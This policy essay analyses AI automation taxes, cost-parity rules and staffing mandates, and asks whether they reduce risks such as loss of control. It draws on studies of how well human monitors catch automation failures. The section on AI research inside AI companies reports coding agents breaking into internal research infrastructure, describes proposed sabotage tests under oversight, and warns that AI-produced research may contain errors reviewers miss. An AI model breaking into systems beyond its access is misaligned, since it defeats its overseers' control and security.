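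FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists no action on Sanders's bill after its referral to committee. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027. Faivre and Cen point out that taxes have a procedural advantage because Congress can pass them through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

Other members of Congress want to tax the data centers where AI runs. According to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Senator Ron Wyden has drafted a tax on the operators' gross receipts, and Representative Andrea Salinas has introduced a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on the electricity the centers use. Salinas expects her tax to raise $1.76 billion a year. An electricity tax encourages companies to make AI more energy-efficient, but the rate is the same whether or not the AI replaces workers.

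### How Casar's tax works

The AI company owes 2 percent of the market value of the tokens its models process or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services (including certain transactions with affiliated companies), whichever is larger. If it sells all its tokens at market value, the revenue amount is always larger. The token amount is larger only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. For example, a company that processes $200 million worth of tokens but earns only $100 million, because many of its users pay nothing, would owe $4 million based on tokens rather than $3 million based on revenue.

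Casar told the *New York Times*, in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, that the two measures prevent companies from "gaming the system" by changing the definition of a token. He said he chose a tax on AI use over simply raising the corporate tax because profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas the AI tax brings in more money as AI replaces more people.

Under PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the starting rates would apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent and rise by formula above that. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, which also counts people who have given up looking for work because they think there is none. The tax would begin a year after the bill became law, and the Treasury could suspend it in an extraordinary national emergency.

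The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor, modeled on the jobs programs of the 1930s. It would give grants to states, cities, schools, nonprofits and others to hire people for work such as child care and building homes. Each job would have to provide at least 30 hours a week, health coverage and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. A person would have to do the main duties, so recipients couldn't spend the money on AI instead.

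### A revenue measure rather than parity

Casar says the tax is meant both to slow job losses and to pay for new jobs. At the starting rates, it could do very little to slow job losses. Suppose a worker costs a firm $80,000 a year and an AI service that does the same work costs $16,000. If the AI company passes on the whole 3 percent tax, the service would cost the firm $480 more a year.

| Tax on the AI service | Tax per worker replaced | Share of worker's cost | Share of saving removed |
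|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (Casar's starting rate on revenue) | $480 | 0.6% | 0.75% |
| 10% | $1,600 | 2% | 2.5% |
| 75% | $12,000 | 15% | 19% |
| 400% (full parity) | $64,000 | 80% | 100% |

A firm that automates to save money spends less on AI than it spent on the worker, so a 3 percent tax on its AI spending is always less than 3 percent of the worker's cost. If AI improves as quickly as the machine in the first section's example, the tax would delay automation of this job by about three weeks.

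Rep. Greg Casar's office says in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that the tax would help offset the tax break firms get for automating a job. If payroll taxes are 15 percent of the worker's cost, the tax would offset 4 percent of that break. The rate would have to be 75 percent to match payroll taxes in full.

Several people in the technology industry have suggested taxes of a similar size. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has raised the idea of a 3 percent tax on revenue from using models, and Gabriel Weinberg, DuckDuckGo's founder, said his company would pay 10 percent on its token use (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). In the example, a firm would keep 97.5 percent of its saving even under the 10 percent tax.

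The rate of Casar's tax would rise with unemployment, but it would have to rise more than a hundredfold to make automation cost as much as human labor. A tenfold rise, to 30 percent, would remove only 7.5 percent of the saving from automation. The rate would also rise in any recession, whether or not AI had caused it. That makes sense for funding a jobs program, which needs more money in a recession, but the increase would come late as a way of slowing automation, because people would already have lost their jobs.

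The bill is better described as a revenue measure, but the revenue per replaced worker is small too. If a job in the new program costs $60,000 a year, the tax on the AI that replaces 125 workers would pay for one such job. The program would fund more jobs than that ratio implies, because the tax also applies to AI that replaces nobody. Every $100 billion of taxable AI revenue would bring in $3 billion, enough for 50,000 jobs. Funding one new job for each job lost solely from the tax on the AI that replaced the worker would require a rate of 375 percent, close to full parity.

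Leddy quotes Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution, who warn that a specific tax on AI "would likely do far less than its supporters hope". They think it would slow adoption without raising enough money to solve the country's debt problem, and would prefer higher taxes on capital in general. Their point about revenue fits the arithmetic here better than their point about adoption, since a 3 percent tax should slow adoption very little. The Korean result is a reason for some caution about that estimate, but the Korean cut applied to expensive equipment whose purchase firms could postpone. Many firms pay for AI services as they use them, and the services are often far cheaper than the labor they replace.

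### Deciding what counts as automation

Rinehart argues that robots are extremely difficult to define formally in a tax law. His example is the programmable controller, a small industrial computer that factories often use on lines where workers still run the machines and check the products. A heavy tax on controllers would also apply to those factories, and might lead them to use less capable equipment without saving any jobs.

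Korea's credit shows that a government can write a workable definition of automation equipment. The credit covered a long list of equipment, from robot controllers and automated warehouses to spinning machines that run at 6,000 meters a minute or more. But the definition was very broad, since the list also included design computers, printers and valves. A tax is also harder to administer than a credit, because firms will try to show that their machines aren't on the list instead of proving that they are.

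Software is harder to list. Rinehart says a failed California bill on automated decisions, AB 1018, was so broad that it would have covered Excel spreadsheets. Casar avoids part of the problem by taxing only large foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most AI products. He also argues that AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers.

Tokens are a poor measure of work. The AI Daily Brief points out that a million tokens could produce spam or a valuable legal analysis. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, and the same content can take two or three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English. The newsletter estimates that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year for two years. At that pace, a fixed tax per token that started at 3 percent of the token price would be six times the price a year later.

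These objections are strong against a fixed charge per token but much weaker against Casar's bill, which taxes the tokens' value. Under the bill, a spam message and a legal analysis that sell for the same price incur the same tax, however many tokens each requires. The drawback, as with any percentage tax, is that the tax on a given task shrinks as AI gets cheaper.

### Counting the workers a machine replaces

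A tax on corporations that replace workers, as Sanders proposed, requires somebody to count those workers. Suppose a company with 1,000 customer service employees doubles its business, buys an AI system, and neither hires nor lays off anyone. Without AI, it might have hired 1,000 more people. A new competitor that starts with AI has no former employees to count.

Even recorded job losses are hard to attribute to AI. Rinehart notes that between 4 and 6 million American jobs end every month, or 480 to 720 million over ten years, so the report's 100 million would be about a fifth of the total or less. An official would have to separate the effects of AI from this ordinary turnover. The comparison does make the report's figure look too small, because the total includes people who leave for better jobs and are replaced.

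Congress could require better records of layoffs related to AI. Representative Sara Jacobs has introduced a bill to make large employers disclose them, and a bipartisan group of senators wants the government to track them, according to Osmonbekov. Such reports would help researchers but would be less reliable as the basis for a tax, because an employer that owed money for each layoff it attributed to AI would have a reason to blame something else.

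Casar's bill mostly avoids the count by using the national unemployment rate. The exception is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since there may be no sale to tax, a company that deploys such a model would owe the tax, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. The Treasury would have to decide whether the growing company in the example had reduced its costs or only kept them from rising. If the Treasury ruled that only layoffs count, firms could avoid the tax by leaving positions unfilled.

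ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) argues that governments should avoid these problems by taxing profits, capital gains or consumption instead of the use of AI. Rinehart adds that such taxes already reach automation, so a robot tax would be redundant. The usual reply is that equipment and software are currently taxed much less than labor. According to Leddy, the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy would correct this by changing the depreciation rules so that machines and labor are taxed roughly equally, which would not require a legal definition of a robot.

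### Moving the computing abroad

Critics also warn that American taxes would send AI work to other countries. The risk depends on what the government taxes. A company can escape a tax on data centers by building them abroad and serving American customers from there. Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation makes this objection to ending data centers' tax breaks. The objection is stronger against the new taxes that Wyden and Salinas want.

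Countries can instead tax sales where the customer is located. Many already make foreign companies collect value-added tax on digital services, and Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports a suggestion to extend those taxes to more services rather than create a new tax for AI. But businesses can usually reclaim value-added tax on what they buy, so the tax would not discourage them from replacing workers.

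The AI Daily Brief expects American businesses to switch to foreign AI providers if only domestic ones have to pay the tax. A 3 percent tax gives them little reason to switch, because moving to a new model takes work and many companies won't send confidential data abroad. A 75 percent tax, the rate that would match payroll taxes in the example, would give them a much stronger reason. The government would then have to collect the tax from foreign providers and from companies that run downloaded models on their own computers, which leaves no invoice to check.

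## Whether these rules slow the risky uses of AI

If a high tax pushes companies toward foreign providers or downloaded models, their use of AI becomes harder to supervise. This is a serious drawback for anyone who supports the tax because they think AI is dangerous.

AI can harm the public through accidents, such as a driverless truck hitting a car. It can also harm the workers it displaces, who lose pay and may never earn as much again. People could also lose control of advanced AI, meaning they could no longer correct it or shut it down.

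Cost-parity rules are best suited to addressing harm to workers, because a worker's loss and a charge based on wages both grow with pay. Accidents and loss of control have no similar link to wages.

### The argument for a brake

The argument that parity rules also reduce those other risks has four premises:

1. The rule reduces the use of the AI it covers.
2. That use is the risky kind.
3. Whatever replaces it is safer.
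4. If the rule keeps a person beside the machine, that person reduces the danger.

A replica fee or a robot tax depends on the first three. A staffing mandate can help through the fourth alone, because a train with both a conductor and automatic brakes may be safer even if the rule doesn't prevent any automation.

The best-known advocates of automation taxes have mostly economic aims. Gates and Casar want to slow job losses and pay for other work, and *Position* (2026) argues for token taxes as a way to reduce AI's economic risks. Faivre and Cen come closer to the safety argument, because they count catastrophic risk among the harms to others that AI companies don't consider when they decide what to build and release. A tax could make companies do less of the harmful activity or switch to something safer.

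Faivre and Cen treat catastrophic risk and job displacement as separate harms, and they warn that a tax on a proxy for a harm can misprice the harm itself. A company may also treat the tax as a fee and continue the taxed activity. Critics such as Rinehart and ITIF object that nobody can cleanly define the machines that replace workers. Even a perfect definition of those machines wouldn't identify which ones are dangerous.

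### Less AI, or AI somewhere else

Some parity rules reduce the automation they cover. The self-checkout closures in Long Beach are the clearest example, while the record royalty probably had almost no effect. Whether the reduction lowers risk depends partly on where automation is used instead.

If a rule in California pushes automated trucks to Texas, it still protects people in California from being hit by them. Pushing AI systems elsewhere doesn't protect people from loss of control in the same way, because a system that nobody could shut down would threaten people everywhere, including in countries that had taxed it heavily.

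A high tax could make misuse harder to stop if companies can escape it by running downloaded models. A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it can't do either once someone has downloaded the model. The tax might therefore reduce the total use of AI but increase the use that nobody monitors.

### Why wages are a poor guide to hazard

Suppose, using invented figures, that two AI systems can each do work that costs a firm 100 when people do it. The first checks invoices. It costs 20, does the job slightly worse than a person (b = −10), and makes mistakes that cost outsiders 1 on average. The second adjusts the control software of a power grid. It costs 60, but it reacts within seconds, which is worth 50 to the firm. Its failures are rare but severe, and they cost outsiders 150 on average.

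| | Invoice checker | Grid controller |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's gain with no rule | 70 | 90 |
| Charge under full parity | 80 | 40 |
| Firm's gain under full parity | −10 | 50 |
| Average harm to outsiders | 1 | 150 |
| Firm's gain if it pays for that harm | 69 | −60 |

Full parity stops the firm from deploying the safe system but not the dangerous one, the grid controller. A flat charge of 80 on each system would have the same effect, because the firm would still gain 10 by deploying the grid controller.

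In this example, full parity is worse than no rule. With no rule, the firm adopts both systems, and the firm and outsiders together gain 9. Under full parity, the firm adopts only the grid controller, and together they lose 60 (the charge only transfers money). If the firm had to pay for the average harm, it would adopt only the invoice checker, and together they would gain 69. These totals leave out the displaced workers, who are a separate reason to want the charge.

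Full cost parity could prevent some harmful uses of AI. A hospital might use a medical chatbot that gives worse advice than a nurse if the chatbot were very cheap and patients bore most of the consequences. Full parity would stop this, as it would stop the use of any machine whose work is worth less to the firm than a person's. The rule may therefore prevent some accidents, since shoddy systems are often unsafe. But it is probably least likely to stop the systems that pose the greatest risk of loss of control. The systems that are hardest to control are likely to be the most capable, and firms are more willing to pay the charge for capable systems.

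The economic case for taxing AI has the same limitation. In the model from *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), a tax on AI becomes worthwhile when people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones. Harmless office software could lead them to consider it, while a dangerous system that replaced only a few specialists would not.

A parity charge also comes late, because a firm owes it only when it puts a model to work in place of a person. By then the developer has trained the model and may have released it. Faivre and Cen argue that a government should tax irreversible harm close to its source, and their example is the unrestricted release of a powerful model without safeguards.

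### Liability, licensing and conditional approval

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so the expected cost rises with the chance and size of an accident. Liability works best when courts can trace the harm to a company and the company can afford to pay for it. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If the company has only $50 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $5 million a year, a twentieth of the expected harm. Liability insurance would help only up to the policy's limit.

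Licensing can work regardless of the company's wealth, because a regulator decides whether to allow a system before it operates. But the regulator needs tests that can tell a safe system from a dangerous one. If the tests are poor, a license may give false assurance, or the regulator may refuse useful systems.

Conditional approval lets a company expand as evidence comes in. California's mileage stages for driverless trucks and the "as safe or safer" standard for one-person train crews both work this way. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, give a formal argument for this kind of rule. In their model, a company decides at each date how far to scale up a new technology and can't scale it back down. Everyone learns about the technology's dangers partly from its use and partly as time passes. The company may know more than the regulator, and may gain more from success or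 suffer less from failure than society does.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy in the model guarantees society a better result in the worst case than a cap on scale that the regulator revises as it learns more. In the adoption condition, t is zero below the cap and infinite above it. Roughly, a company that stays below the cap does so because it sees some value in waiting, and its caution doesn't hurt society. The cap stops a company that wants to go faster, however much it values speed. A fixed charge might not, since a company that values the technology enough will pay it.

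The regulator also has no reason to abandon the cap later, unlike a government that has promised to end a robot tax. But the model has only one company, so it leaves out foreign rivals, and it assumes the regulator can observe and limit the scale of the technology.

Slowing AI with parity rules can also limit what people learn from using it. If a charge stops a harmless system such as the invoice checker, regulators and developers lose a low-risk chance to find out how such systems fail.

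The advantage of parity rules is that a wage is much easier to measure than a hazard. If nobody can yet test an AI system for the dangers that matter, a crude charge may look better than a license based on tests that don't work. This is a reasonable argument for slowing AI in general, but it holds only if the AI that the charge stops is at least as risky as the AI that remains.

### What does the work instead

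When a parity rule keeps a machine from doing a job, a person usually does it instead, and people cause accidents too. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The researchers work for Waymo, and the result does not cover heavy trucks or driving in snow. Still, a difference that large makes it hard to defend on safety grounds a rule that keeps human taxi drivers at the wheel.

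Safety is barely at issue in several of the other cases. Using an actor instead of a replica in a yogurt commercial, for example, doesn't make anyone physically safer. At the ports, the terminal that automated its cranes reported fewer injuries afterward, which suggests that delaying automation may sometimes put workers at greater risk.

Keeping a human clerk instead of software reduces the risk of losing control of AI only slightly, because most of the software that would replace the clerk couldn't become a system that nobody can shut down.

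### How well people supervise machines

Staffing mandates keep a person beside the machine, so their effect on safety depends on whether that person notices when it fails. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers in a flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught 33 percent of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82 percent when it varied, presumably because they had learned not to trust it. Volunteers who only had to watch the system caught nearly all of its failures. This last result supports Long Beach's rule barring self-checkout attendants from other work that interferes with supervising.

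However, people find it hard to stay attentive while monitoring. In a 1948 study, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26 percent in the second. Conductors and truck monitors work shifts much longer than two hours.

An automated aid can also make people miss problems they would otherwise have caught. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some of the students in a simulated flight an aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, those students missed it 41 percent of the time, while students with the same gauges but no aid missed the same problems 3 percent of the time. The subjects were students, not flight crews as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes them, but later experiments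 with professional pilots found similar errors.

A second person doesn't necessarily catch the automation's mistakes. Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone and found that the crews were just as likely to miss a problem the automation hadn't reported, or to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it. Warning people about this tendency made them less likely to follow bad advice, but no better at noticing what the automation had missed. This weakens the case for the federal train-crew rule, although a conductor also has duties other than watching a screen, such as setting hand brakes.

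People are better at catching a system's errors when they have information of their own. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault had produced wrong risk scores for some calls. The staff, who could also hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, were more likely to override a score when it was wrong.

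Advice from a machine can improve or harm a person's judgment, depending on how good the advice is. Tschandl and colleagues (2020) asked 302 people, mostly doctors, to diagnose skin lesions from images. With help from a good AI system, their accuracy rose from 63.6 to 77 percent. When the researchers deliberately made the AI's answers wrong, accuracy fell below what the same people had achieved alone, even among experts.

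Supervisors therefore face what *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls a trade-off between automation bias and doing everything themselves. A firm that keeps a supervisor voluntarily loses the savings from automation if the supervisor redoes all the work. Under a staffing mandate, the firm has to pay for the supervisor's time anyway, so careful checking costs it little extra. The firm still has an incentive to fill that time with other tasks, unless the rule forbids this.

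In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the staff in each test car from two people to one. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. A second person might have seen her or told the driver to put the phone away. But the second person's main job had been to record data on a laptop, so keeping two people in the car might not have saved her. Monitoring the driver's attention would have addressed the problem more directly than a minimum headcount.

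### AI research inside AI companies

AI research may be the use of AI that matters most for loss of control. If AI systems can do most of the work of building better ones, known as recursive self-improvement (RSI), they could become much more capable before anyone learns to control them. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's admission that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI."

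OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. Whether cost parity with human labor would discourage this depends on what a researcher costs. Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's average stock pay in 2025 at $1.5 million per employee, or about $6,000 for each of 250 working days, before salary. That average covers all staff, and Epoch AI estimates that individual AI researchers earn anywhere from about $50,000 a year as postdocs to over $30 million as superstars.

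At $6,000 a day, the AI costs 40 percent as much as the researcher who uses it. The charge under full parity depends on how much human work the AI replaces. A generous upper limit is 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, the average time OpenAI's agents ran according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026).

| Researcher-days of work the AI replaces each day | Human cost of that work | Full-parity charge per day | Yearly charge for 1,000 researchers |
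|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $2,400 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | $6,000 | $3,600 | $0.9 billion |
| 5.7 | $34,200 | $31,800 | $8 billion |

The last row assumes that an agent gets as much done in eight hours as a researcher. That greatly overstates the agent's output, since the agents completed only 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. The second row seems more realistic. A charge of $0.9 billion would be 2 percent of the $45 billion in cash that OpenAI is on track to burn this year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

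Even under full parity, speed would give the company a strong reason to automate. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Rundown AI, METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and progress on well-defined tasks may not carry over to messier research. But if AI assistance saves even a few weeks in a race against rivals, a charge of 2 percent of yearly cash burn is unlikely to stop a company from using it.

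OpenAI's spending suggests that wages are not the main consideration. By mid-August, its heaviest users were already using over $7,000 worth of AI a day, according to The News International, which is more than average daily stock pay. The median was then just over $600, so it roughly quadrupled by October. That fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. These comparisons use list prices, which overstate what the AI costs OpenAI to run.

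OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If that was the most they would give up, they valued six people with agents about as much as ten without. At the prices above, the swap would save $24,000 a day in pay and cost $14,400 a day in AI, so full parity would erase the $9,600 gain and the team might well keep its four people. But the company could also keep all ten people and give them agents. No workers would then be displaced, so a rule based on the number of displaced workers would not apply.

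Casar's tax would matter even less. If its token measure covers a company's internal use, the starting rate of 2 percent would add at most $48 to the median researcher's $2,400 a day. If the company already owes more under the revenue measure, extra internal use might not increase its tax.

A staffing mandate would constrain companies more. Suppose a law required one human monitor for each running agent, as the port contract sometimes requires an operator for each crane. At $500 a day per monitor, covering 5.7 agent workdays would add $2,850, which is more than the AI itself costs. Companies would probably run fewer agents or give each agent larger tasks.

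Those monitors probably would not catch the most important mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two experiments in which people judged answers from an AI system that they knew was usually, but not always, right. In one, people who researched the answers online became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research by AI may contain errors that are especially hard for reviewers to find, because training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to people. Reviewers who must check a large volume quickly will miss even more.

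A company could measure this instead of assuming it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tests in which an AI system is told to try to sabotage research while the company's normal oversight is running. A rule that limited the number of agents based on the results would tie the limit to the hazard and reward better supervision, whether by people or software.

In July 2026, OpenAI's coding agents broke into its internal research infrastructure. In response, the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks and cut one class of computing allocation by 59 percent, The News International reports. The pause was voluntary, and researchers' use of agents kept climbing. Still, the security failure interrupted frontier training, which a charge of a few thousand dollars per researcher would probably not have done.

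### Less revenue for frontier development

Supporters of parity rules could reply that the rules slow research indirectly. AI companies fund research partly by selling AI to other firms, so a rule that slows those sales leaves less money for the next model.

Nobody appears to have estimated the size of this effect. It must be tiny for the rules already in force, because they cover performers, train crews, port cranes and checkouts, which together can supply only a very small share of the leading AI companies' revenue.

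A parity rule for the whole economy could cost much more. Suppose an AI company spends $45 billion a year more than it earns, as OpenAI is on track to do. If its revenue is $50 billion, a figure invented for this example, it spends $95 billion in total. A rule that cuts sales by 10 percent would reduce revenue by $5 billion. The company might save $2 billion by serving fewer customers, leaving a gap of $3 billion. It could close the gap by cutting its spending by about 3 percent or by raising the money from investors, who already cover almost half of its spending.

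Investors may matter more than current sales. The Information reports that OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, and investors who fund losses on that scale are counting on much larger revenue later. Much of that revenue may depend on replacing expensive workers with cheap AI. If investors believed that full parity would last, they might cut their funding by far more than the sales lost in the first year. But they might equally expect a later government to repeal the rule, or AI to become so much better than people that customers would pay the charge.

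If customers use less AI, a company with long contracts for chips could use the idle ones to train models, and a charge that applied only to customers' use would make that more attractive. In the short run, a parity rule could therefore shift computing power from commercial work, much of it low-risk, to frontier research.

A tax could also reduce risk without slowing AI deployment. Faivre and Cen want to use some of the revenue from AI taxes to pay for oversight, because regulators struggle to compete with AI companies for experts. A 3 percent tax on $50 billion in revenue would raise $1.5 billion a year, enough to hire 3,000 people at $500,000 each. Casar's bill would spend the money on jobs instead.
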